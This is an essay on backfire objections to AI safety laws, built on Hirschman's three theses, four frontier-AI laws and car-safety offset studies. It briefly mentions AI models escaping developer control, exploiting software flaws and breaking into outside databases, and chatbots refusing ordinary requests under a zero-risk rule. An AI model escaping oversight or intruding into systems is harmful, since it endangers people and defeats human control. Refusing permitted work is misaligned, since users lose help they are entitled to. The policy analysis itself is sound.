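# When arguments that AI safety regulation will backfire hold up against the evidence

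## The objections to AI safety rules and three forms they take

AI safety regulation requires AI developers to look for serious dangers in their systems, reduce them, and report them to a regulator or the public. Most of it applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators have in mind dangers such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no human directs, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Such rules already apply in California and the European Union, and will take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027.

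Some opponents of AI safety rules think the dangers are imaginary. Others agree that the dangers are worth reducing but argue that a rule will make them worse, do nothing to reduce them, or harm something more valuable. Arguments of this second kind are backfire objections.

Politicians, companies and lawyers have all raised such objections. In February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said that when a massive, established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models would throttle the development of frontier AI in Europe. That December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a safety bill with a memorandum complaining that the draft would impose broad duties "without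 adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Lawyers at the firm Akerman pointed out in June 2026 that neither California nor New York yet had a clear way to check whether a developer keeps to its own safety plan. The same month, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which Sacks put at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). In July, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues described an emerging "patchwork" of state laws that developers must now follow all at once (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In December, Axios reported that Sacks had called a legislative plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", meaning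 the bending of rules to serve the companies they should restrain.

These speakers take different positions on regulation. Hochul signed the bill and negotiated amendments to it. Akerman's lawyers raised the gap in verification while describing an Illinois bill that would fill it with outside audits, so their complaint points towards a stricter law. The industry was also divided. A September 2025 analysis of California's bill for the State Assembly listed Anthropic as a supporter, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents, and three more business associations as opposed to the bill unless it was amended.

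### Hirschman's three theses

Arguments like these are much older than AI. The economist Albert O. Hirschman collected two centuries of them in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He started from a 1949 lecture in which the sociologist T. H. Marshall described citizenship as growing from civil rights to the vote and then to social protection. Hirschman observed that each advance had provoked a fierce counterattack, and that the attackers kept making the same three claims.

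Perversity is the claim that a rule or reform will worsen the problem it is meant to reduce. Hirschman's classic example is Edmund Burke, who argued in 1790 that the French Revolution's attempt at liberty would end in tyranny.

Futility is the claim that a reform will leave the problem about as it was. When European states extended the vote, the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca argued that a small organised class rules every society whatever its electoral law, so universal suffrage would not change who held real power. People who argue this way often go on to question motives, reasoning that if a reform does nothing for its supposed beneficiaries, somebody else must be gaining from it. In the 1960s, critics of American welfare programmes said the real beneficiaries were the administrators and social workers the programmes employed. Vance's question about incumbents has the same structure,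 with AI companies as the suspected beneficiaries.

Jeopardy is the claim that a reform may work but will damage something more valuable, usually something an earlier generation struggled to win. One of Hirschman's examples is Friedrich Hayek's warning that the welfare state would endanger individual liberty.

Hirschman noticed that the perversity and futility objections rest on opposite views of society. People who predict a perverse result think society is volatile, so that one change sets off a chain of reactions that ends up undoing it, while those who predict futility think society is rigid, governed by deep regularities that legislation barely affects.

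### One slogan, several arguments

A slogan heard in a legislature seldom fits neatly under one of these headings. "Development will move abroad," for example, can express all three objections. It is a futility objection if the speaker means that a laboratory will close in California and the same people will train the same model in another country with the same care, leaving the risk unchanged. It is a perversity objection if the speaker means that they will settle where nobody checks their work and take fewer precautions, which increases the risk. It is a jeopardy objection if the speaker regrets the lost jobs, taxes and national strength, and such a speaker may have no view about risk. Each objection needs different evidence. Futility requires evidence that the work resumed elsewhere, and perversity also requires a comparison of precautions in the two places. Jeopardy requires figures on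 jobs and investment, and an argument that these matter more than the safety gained.

The other common objections divide in the same way.

| Objection | As futility | As perversity | As jeopardy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development will move abroad | The same work goes on elsewhere at the same risk | The work goes on where precautions are weaker | Jobs, taxes and national strength go with it |
| The rules entrench the largest companies | Incumbents shape rules that ask only for what they already do | Dangerous systems end up with a few companies that no rival keeps in check | Competition and open research shrink |
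| Nobody can enforce the rules | Developers comply on paper and change nothing | Paper compliance reassures the public, which stops watching | Real enforcement would need intrusive monitoring of research |
| The rules cost more than they save | Staff write documents that reduce no risk | Delay holds back tools that defend against AI attacks | Useful products reach people late |
| A rival country takes the lead | The rival builds the same systems anyway | A less careful rival builds the most dangerous systems first | Military and economic power drains away |

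Sorted into these three forms, the objections that open this section are narrower than they sound. Sacks's warning about China is a jeopardy argument, because the thing at risk is the American lead. It becomes a perversity argument only with the further premise that a Chinese lead would make AI itself more dangerous, and that premise needs its own defence. Kaplan's complaint is also a jeopardy argument, because the thing at risk is European industry. Akerman's point about verification is a futility argument. The "patchwork" complaint is about the cost of following several laws at once, which makes it a modest jeopardy argument, and it would be equally strong if every one of those laws worked perfectly.

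### Why a rule cannot be both futile and perverse

A little notation helps here. Let R₀ be the level of some risk without the rule, which is the baseline, and R₁ the level of the same risk with the rule in place. Then:

- perversity is the claim that R₁ > R₀;
- futility is the claim that R₁ ≈ R₀;
- jeopardy allows that R₁ < R₀, but adds that the rule lowers some other good V from V₀ to V₁, and that the loss V₀ − V₁ matters more than the gain R₀ − R₁.

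The perversity and futility objections cannot both be true of the same risk over the same period, because a rule cannot increase a danger and also leave it unchanged. Yet people often argue the two together, saying in one paragraph that developers will ignore the law and in the next that it will drive them out of the country. These claims conflict because a company that can safely ignore a law has no reason to leave the country to escape it.

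A critic can honestly hold something close to both futility (the rule will do nothing) and perversity (it will make things worse). One way is to distinguish between companies. Suppose that ten laboratories come under a rule, and nine comply and become somewhat safer, while the tenth moves to a country without rules and drops its precautions. The rule has backfired overall if the added danger from the tenth exceeds the reduction at the other nine, which has a definite answer even if nobody can calculate it precisely. Another way is to speak in probabilities, as in "It will most likely do nothing, and there is some chance that it makes things worse." But a critic who switches to futility when the evidence for perversity runs out can't go on arguing as though perversity were still supported.

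Futility and jeopardy are easier to combine, since a rule can fail to reduce a risk and still be expensive. *Rules for Robots*, Broughel's 2023 paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes arguments similar to both. It warns that hasty rules could put the United States at a disadvantage in the race to develop advanced AI, and that rules may fail to keep pace with the technology. Both could be true, because a rule that was out of date when it took effect would still cost money to follow.

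### What the labels cannot settle

Hirschman called the three theses "rhetorics of intransigence" and thought that they shut down debate. But an argument's type does not show whether it is right, as his own examples illustrate. Burke predicted in 1790 that France would fall under the command of a popular general, and Napoleon seized power in 1799. Mosca's prediction looks much worse, because the spread of the vote came before a major expansion of social insurance, which is hard to explain if the vote changed nothing. Hayek's warning has not come true in the sense that would matter most, since the large welfare states of western Europe are still democracies.

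The French sociologist Raymond Boudon, whose work dealt with the unintended effects of social action, pressed an objection of this kind in the journal *Le Débat* in 1992. Perverse effects do occur, some reforms are useless, and others endanger valuable things, so a critic who says so may be right. Hirschman replied in the same journal with a narrower claim. His title called the intransigent argument an *idée reçue*, a received idea, and he was criticizing people who invoke one of the theses by reflex, before they have looked at the case.

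That narrower claim seems defensible, but it supports less than the book's admirers sometimes want. A long record of failed warnings is some reason to distrust the next warning of the same type only if the record is a fair sample, and Hirschman's is not. Most later readers approve of the vote and the welfare state, so the warnings against them were likely to look foolish in retrospect. His three waves leave out American Prohibition, which enriched organised crime. Estimating how often backfire objections come true requires counting the reforms that people later regretted as well.

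Hirschman was equally sceptical of reformers' stock arguments. The *synergy illusion* is the belief that good things always go together, so a new reform can only strengthen older ones. The *imminent-danger thesis* is that disaster will follow unless we act at once. Reformers who claim to have *history on their side* treat their preferred outcome as inevitable and resistance as futile.

All three arguments appear in the debate over AI. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed that state's safety law in July 2026, the Daily Herald quoted him as saying that guardrails could "benefit both industry and the public". California's legislators wrote into their own law a finding that greater transparency can also advance competition. That may be true, but it is a prediction about markets and needs evidence as much as the opposite prediction, that the law will entrench incumbents. Claims of urgency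 are harder to judge, because sometimes the danger is close. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report written by a large group for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats urgency more carefully than most. It notes that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, and it expects such incidents to become more frequent. It gives equal weight to the risk that lawmakers who act too early will entrench ineffective policies and the risk that lawmakers who wait will leave society exposed. Both camps also appeal to history. Some advocates of regulation say that rules are coming anyway and that companies had better help to write them. Some opponents say that the technology is coming anyway and conclude that rules are pointless, which is a futility argument.

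Hirschman advised people to assess the dangers of both action and inaction as well as they can, while recognizing that nobody can know the bad consequences of either with certainty. For AI, this means that an official who predicts harm from a safety law and one who predicts harm from its absence should both compare what happens with the law to what would have happened without it.

### The laws in dispute

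Much of the argument is about four laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the part of the EU AI Act that covers general-purpose models. They rely mainly on documents, reports and fines, and none of them requires a developer to get a licence before training a model.

The three American laws share most of their wording. California's, reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models". These are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that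 such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and might then need a law of their own.

This law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

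A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces these risks, and must review it every year. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

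The futility objection, that the law "changes nothing", is plausible about the first publication of frameworks but much weaker about the rest of SB 53. Each developer writes its own framework, and the law lists ten topics it must cover but sets no level of safety it must reach. The legislators stated that the major developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently or fully enough, so those companies were already close to what the law requires. SB 53 adds a penalty for violating a published framework, as well as incident reports and protection for staff.

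The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's trained parameters counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Late amendments limited several categories of incident to cases of actual harm and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York softened its law in a similar way. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, but it is stricter than California's law in a few places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and violations after the first can bring fines of up to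 $3 million each. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and share its running costs. The office can write further rules, though it has not yet done so, and how strict the law becomes will depend partly on them.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. At least on paper, this answers Akerman's complaint about verification. The duty to have a framework also begins only in 2028, while registration starts in 2027.

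The EU's rules cover smaller models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* classes a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and was trained with more than roughly 10²³ operations. Its provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk". The provider, open-source or not, must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The rules have no revenue threshold.

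| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10²³ operations; 10²⁵ for systemic risk |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
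| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the Commission may evaluate models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ by more than the table shows. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer in California, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for a bigger company the share is smaller still. The European ceiling, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, grows with the company's turnover, reaching €600 million at a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026. They include demanding documents, obtaining access to a model and ordering corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act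 Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The objection that penalties are crushing is therefore far more plausible against the EU's rules than against California's, which are more open to the objection that penalties are too weak.

The laws also partly address the complaint about a patchwork of rules. All three states allow officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, if one is ever created, although Illinois would require the standard to include audits. California's law overrides newer local rules on the same subject. Even some advocates of light regulation accept the general approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

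The last thing to check in any of these laws is its territorial scope, because the argument that developers will move abroad depends on it. A location rule binds companies that work in a place, so they can escape it by leaving, whereas a market-access rule binds any company that sells or operates there, wherever it is based. New York's act covers frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates in the state, even in part. The EU's duties apply to any company that places a model on the European market, and providers based outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it. A developer that moved its laboratory from New York to Singapore but kept serving customers in New York and Paris would still have to file the reports that New York and the EU require.

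## How to test a claim that a safety rule backfires

It is easy to find out whom a safety law covers by reading it, but harder to find out whether it reduces harm. The harm would have changed anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. Economists and traffic engineers have argued over this problem since 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. Their methods can also be used to study AI rules, where several of their mistakes are possible too.

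### Five steps

Suppose a law requires outside testing of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) before companies sell them, and a critic says the law will backfire because customers will trust a tested agent too much. The objection is reasonable.

The critic should first name a specific harm that can be counted, such as an agent destroying a customer's data, because "safety" is too broad to measure. The choice of harm can determine whether the rule appears to backfire, since a rule may reduce one kind of accident and increase another.

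The next step is to spell out the mechanism, meaning who will behave differently and why, because this yields further predictions. In this case, customers see the certificate, stop checking the agent's work, and miss errors they used to catch. The extra losses should then fall on customers who knew about the certificate and used to check. If losses rise just as much among customers who had never heard of it, the critic has the wrong explanation.

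Then the critic must set the baseline, which is what would have happened without the law. Last year's total losses won't work as a baseline if people are using agents more every month. Road deaths show how a raw total can mislead. According to LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, 36,254 people died on American roads in 1994 and 36,650 in 2018. But Americans were driving much further, and deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017. For agents, the equivalent rate would be losses per million tasks.

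The critic should also say how large the effect will be and by when, as supporters of rules have sometimes done. Proponents of seat belt standards predicted that deaths among car occupants would fall by 10 to 25% by 1972, and a sponsor of the 1970 workplace safety act expected injuries to halve by 1980, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. Anyone could check those forecasts when the date arrived. No one can do that with a warning that a law "could harm innovation", because it gives neither a size nor a date. Peltzman (1981), in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, complained that conjuring up rationales for regulation was "too easy a sport", and urged economists to measure whether the problems they described were trivial or large. Reasons why regulation will fail are just as easy to invent, so critics should measure the problems they describe too.

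The last step is to look for a comparison group: similar people or companies that the rule does not cover. The standard method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losses in a state with the testing law rise from 100 to 120 per million tasks, while losses in a similar state without the law rise from 100 to 150. Looking only at the first state, the law seems to have added 20 losses. But losses rose by 50 where there was no law, so the estimated effect is 20 − 50 = −30, a benefit. In symbols, with A for the regulated group and B for the unregulated one:

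effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

The method assumes that without the law both states would have seen the same change. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the two moved together in the years before the law. They also need some places without the law. The economist David Autor explains this with speed limits in his lecture notes, *Safety Regulation and Value of a Statistical Life* (2004). In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise their limit from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and 37 of them did so that year. Researchers could then compare the change in deaths in those states with the change in the rest. If every state had raised its limit at once, they couldn't have made this comparison.

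### The offset formula

Let D be a rule's direct benefit: the harm it would prevent if everybody otherwise went on behaving as before. Let k be the offset, the share of that benefit that people's responses cancel. The net benefit, which is the fall in risk from R₀ to R₁, is then

R₀ − R₁ = D(1 − k).

Futility needs k near 1, and perversity needs k above 1. Jeopardy needs a separate loss, L, that is larger than D(1 − k).

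To continue the invented example, suppose agents would cause 100 serious losses a year without the law, and testing would catch the faults behind 30 of them, so D is 30. But customers who have stopped checking cause some new losses.

| New losses from careless customers (invented) | Offset k | Losses with the law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | Full benefit |
| 9 | 0.3 | 79 | Most of the benefit survives |
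| 27 | 0.9 | 97 | Nearly futile |
| 30 | 1 | 100 | Futile |
| 39 | 1.3 | 109 | Perverse |

A critic who finds nine careless customers has shown that carelessness offsets some of the benefit of testing. To show that the law backfires, the critic would also have to show that carelessness causes more losses than testing prevents.

Testing a jeopardy claim requires measuring the law's net benefit and the other damage it causes in the same unit. If each loss costs $10 million, the net benefit at k = 0.3 is 21 losses avoided, or $210 million a year, and the critic must show other damage worth more than that. At k = 0.9 the net benefit is only $30 million, so much less damage is enough. A partial offset therefore helps the jeopardy argument even when it is too small to support the other two. The estimate of other damage, L, needs as much scrutiny as k because it often comes from forecasts of compliance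 costs, which have their own errors.

A rule can also do nothing because D is close to zero. If developers ignore the testing law, or the tests find no faults, there is no benefit to cancel, and k has no meaning. Akerman's lawyers complained that nobody could verify developers' compliance, which is a problem with D. Inspections can raise a low D, while a high k calls for a different rule or for changing whatever makes people careless.

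Traffic researchers use the same formula with the sign reversed. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter on how drivers react to safety measures, multiplies the change that engineers expect by (1 + f), so f is −k. In one of its examples, an experiment, a car with stronger acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of safety margin when they crossed in front of oncoming traffic. They used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, which makes k about 0.74. Painted pedestrian crossings are a perverse case. Over five years, drivers hit 177 people at 400 marked crossings and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but the risk to each pedestrian was still about twice as high, probably because the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

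The offset can be negative too, if a measure makes people more cautious. Fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that crashes happen.

### Peltzman's drivers

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have a set of safety features. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. That means 120 deaths without them for every 100 with them, so D was 20 deaths, or about a sixth of the baseline of 120.

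Peltzman objected that the engineers had assumed people would keep driving the same way. In his account, drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which means speed, thrills and time saved. A safer car lowers the risk at any given speed, so drivers can be expected to give up some of the added safety to drive faster.

Theory does not settle how much of a safety gain is offset by riskier behaviour. In a simple textbook model from LibreTexts, x is the risk of an accident, y is the intensity of driving, S is the quality of the safety equipment, and y = Sx. A driver who values both intensity and safety maximises (1 − x)y, which equals Sx(1 − x) and is greatest at x = ½ whatever the value of S. Doubling the quality of the equipment from 1 to 2 leaves the risk at 50% and doubles the intensity. An engineer who assumed that driving intensity would not change would have predicted a risk of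 25%. The offset is complete only because of the formula chosen for the driver's preferences. With other preferences, the driver keeps some of the extra safety or ends up less safe than before.

Peltzman had to settle the question by measurement. He related past death rates to economic and other variables, used the equations to predict the death rate without the rules, and compared the prediction with the actual rate. The two were about the same, and he called the offsets "virtually complete", which puts k close to 1. His data over time also suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. His mechanism predicts this pattern, since a seat belt protects the driver but not the person the driver hits.

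Even taken at face value, this result means that regulation failed to reduce road deaths as a whole and backfired only for pedestrians and for non-fatal accidents. One weakness is that the pattern appeared in the figures over time but not in Peltzman's cross-sectional data, which compared different places in the same period. His monograph of December that year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), worded the finding more cautiously, calling the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking by drivers.

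### The replies

Critics first challenged the baseline. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), printed with a reply by Peltzman, H. C. Joksch reported that he had rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. He also objected that some of the variables were arbitrary, some were correlated with one another, and important factors were missing. If the predicted death rate shifts whenever a researcher makes a different reasonable choice, so does the estimate of k.

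In *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* (1977), Leon Robertson argued that Peltzman had used death rates that combined categories that should have been separate, and poor proxies for what he wanted to measure. Robertson modified the model to account for whether cars or motorcycles were involved, and removed the distorting variables. In the revised model, regulation had reduced deaths among car occupants and left pedestrian deaths unchanged, with no sign of riskier driving, which implies a k of about 0.

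Most economists who revisited the question in the 1980s reached conclusions between the two, though closer to Robertson's. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it, so k was above 0 and well below 1. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, showed that Peltzman's result was sensitive to reasonable changes in his model, and estimated that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note on Peltzman's Theory of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran the basic Peltzman model on richer data and found little or no offset.

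Peltzman came to agree that his 1975 study was crude, calling it "a primitive piece of work" in a November 2016 interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still held to the idea behind it, saying that his critics accept that some offsetting response occurs and that the debate is about its size in particular cases. In saying so, he gave up the claim that made the study famous, because a k of 0.2 also counts as some offsetting, and only a k of 1 would mean that the rules had failed.

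### Seat belt laws, state by state

None of these studies had a good comparison group, because federal rules on new cars applied everywhere at once. Laws requiring people to wear seat belts allowed a better comparison, because states adopted them at different times. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and by the mid-1990s every state except New Hampshire had one. In the years between, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

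Cohen and Einav used this staggered timing in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They assembled yearly figures on belt use and deaths for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, and asked separately how much the laws raised belt use and how much belt use reduced deaths.

Laws that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted raised seat belt use by about 22 percentage points, while laws that let them fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for another offence raised it by about 11. The effect was immediate and did not fade.

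The estimated effect of seat belts on deaths depended heavily on the method. A simple comparison across states implausibly linked a 1% rise in belt use to about 0.11% more deaths among car occupants. A likely reason is that people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and allowed for national trends, a 1% rise in use went with 0.05% fewer deaths. This probably still understated the benefit, since a state with a worsening safety record may campaign for belts. They therefore isolated the change in belt use that came from the laws, whose timing seemed to depend on legislative agendas and not on deaths, and the estimated reduction in deaths rose to 0.13%.

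In one version of the model, each extra percentage point of seat belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68% to the government's target of 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year.

Cohen and Einav tested Peltzman's mechanism by looking at deaths among people outside the cars. If belted drivers took more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died as belt use rose, but they found no statistically significant increase. They also showed why earlier researchers had found one. Comparing states without allowing for their lasting differences makes belts appear to harm pedestrians, for the same reason that it made belts look deadly to drivers. One version of the analysis did show an unexplained rise of about 8% in deaths outside cars under the stricter type of law, but the rise disappeared in another version.

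A finding of "no significant increase" doesn't rule out an increase, so we also need to check how large an offset the data could have missed. At the upper end of the usual 95% margin of error, a 1% rise in belt use would add about 0.2% to deaths outside cars. Roughly 5,000 people a year died outside cars and 35,000 inside them, so the extra deaths would have cancelled about a fifth of the lives saved, and the law would still have reduced deaths overall.

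Cohen and Einav's estimate of 1,500 to 3,000 lives saved a year was still much lower than the 5,536 that the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, expected from the same rise in belt use. Treating the regulator's forecast as D and their estimate as the net benefit gives a k between 0.46 and 0.73. But they attributed the gap to the way the regulator had measured belt use, not to reckless driving. In that case, D was too high from the start, and drivers had cancelled little or none of the benefit. A shortfall is therefore evidence of an offset only after someone has checked the forecast.

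Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that such promises are routinely too high. Crash tests and studies of police accident reports put the reduction in deaths from seat belts at 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states or countries put it at around 10%. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that these figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they attribute much of the gap to bias. Crash tests have no driver who might speed up when belted. Accident reports leave out trips without accidents, and people who wear belts tend to be careful in other ways. Maheshri and Winston note that a 2024 update of the seat belt study, with 22 more years of data, reached results consistent with the original.

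The strongest modern evidence for a large offset concerns airbags and antilock brakes. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag and 270 who switched to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips, which would put k near 1. But they did not observe how fast anyone drove, and their sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

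| Study | Measure | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| Peltzman, 1975 | Compulsory equipment in new cars | About 1 |
| Robertson | Same | About 0 |
| Crandall and Graham | Same | Above 0, well below 1 |
| Graham and Garber | Same | Below 1 |
| Garbacz | Same | About 0 |
| Science Serving Society | Compulsory belt wearing | Between −0.2 and 0.1 |
| Cohen and Einav | Compulsory belt wearing | Not distinguishable from 0 |
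| Winston and colleagues | Airbags and antilock brakes | Near 1, from few injuries |

None of these studies shows k clearly above 1 for road deaths as a whole. After fifty years of argument, the evidence on seat belts supports a small offset at most. The offset is probably larger for brakes, because drivers can feel the difference in braking.

### How such tests go wrong

The car safety literature is also a record of errors, and people on both sides of the AI debate can repeat them.

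Famous failures are easier to find than ordinary successes. The Fraser Institute's chapter describes Peltzman's 1975 result, adds that drivers with antilock brakes follow other cars more closely and that racing drivers crashed more often once they had better neck protection, and mentions none of the critics. Someone who had read only that chapter would estimate k for car safety rules at about 1. The remedy is to choose the type of rule first and then count every case of it, including those where the rule did roughly what its sponsors hoped.

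Timing can mislead both critics and supporters of a rule. A new rule can cause a temporary shock, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, did in some markets, and a critic who stops measuring after a year will report the shock as permanent. Supporters make the opposite mistake when they credit a rule with a trend that was already under way. Maheshri and Winston calculate that the American road death rate fell by about 3% a year on average from 1920 to 2010. At that pace it drops by about a quarter in any ten years, so almost any safety rule passed in that period could seem to have greatly reduced deaths within a decade. For example, deaths fell by 15% in the year after the government imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, as Autor notes, but they had already been trending downwards, and there was an oil crisis. Crash and death rates also fell on roads where the limit had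 not changed.

Comparisons can also mislead when people choose whether to adopt a safety measure. Winston and colleagues found that cautious drivers were more likely to buy cars with airbags, so anyone who simply compared cars with and without them would have credited the airbags with the effects of careful driving. Comparing AI companies that sign a voluntary safety code with companies that refuse runs the same risk, because careful companies may be more willing to sign.

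A rule can also change what people record. After a Nigerian state made motorcycle helmets compulsory, recorded motorcyclist deaths rose from 5 in two years to 18, and the death rate per registered motorcycle nearly tripled. The law may have backfired, but officials may also have begun to keep better records, and the numbers are tiny. This confusion is especially likely with AI safety laws, because several require companies to report incidents. More reports in the first year would be a sign that the law was working as intended, and almost no evidence of whether AI had become more dangerous.

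The last mistake is to compare a real option with an ideal one. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised colleagues who found a gap between an actual market and a perfect one and concluded that the government should step in, without asking whether an actual government would do better. He called this the "nirvana approach". *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) finds the same mistake in proposals for governing AI. Zhang argues that advocates of licensing and audits describe the failings of AI companies at length but seldom show that officials with less expertise and slower information would control the risks better. Some proposals also measure AI against a world without risk. Zhang's example is a Chinese regulation on generative AI that forbids so many outputs that it amounts to a zero-risk standard, which predictably leads chatbots to refuse ordinary requests.

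These advocates should compare R₀, the risk without a rule, with R₁, the risk under the rule as real officials would enforce it. Instead, they compare R₀ with zero. Opponents of regulation make the opposite mistake when they compare R₁ with the risk in a market that corrects itself. Zhang comes close to this mistake, writing that under sufficient market forces AI companies will make their systems less risky "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". This is plausible for faults that customers notice, and Zhang says that self-regulation works best there. But customers cannot see whether a developer protects its model against theft, and most of the victims of a stolen model would not be customers.

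### Choosing a technology to compare with AI

AI safety laws are new, so most arguments about them borrow evidence from other fields. No field resembles AI in every way, but it only needs to resemble AI in the respect that the objection depends on.

Even within car safety, drivers' response to one device is a poor guide to their response to another. The 1991 chapter on drivers' reactions found that people respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes or tyres. It found no measurable response to changes they cannot see, such as reinforcing beams inside the doors, and little response to devices that only reduce injuries in a crash. A rule that makes developers guard their models' parameters against theft resembles the door beams, because few users will know about it and none will behave differently. A public safety certificate is more like the painted crossing. The objection that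 users will become careless is therefore reasonable against the certificate but weak against the security rule.

For a comparison with another safety rule to hold, the incentives must also match. In Peltzman's argument, drivers take more risks because seat belts make a crash less harmful to them. A law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan does not reduce the developer's losses from an accident, so the same reasoning gives no reason to expect recklessness. It would apply if the law protected compliant companies from lawsuits.

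The right comparison depends on the objection. A case used to test the claim that developers will move abroad should resemble AI in how easily people and equipment can move and in whether leaving gets a company out of the rule. A case used to test the claim that nobody can enforce the rules should resemble AI in whether outsiders can copy the product and whether inspectors can detect a breach. Encryption software resembles an open-weight model in this respect, since anyone with a copy can pass it on. It is a poor guide to the training of a frontier model, which takes a very large computing cluster that is hard to hide. Medicines are useful for studying the harm from delay, because patients can die waiting for a drug, but they are of little use for studying copying.

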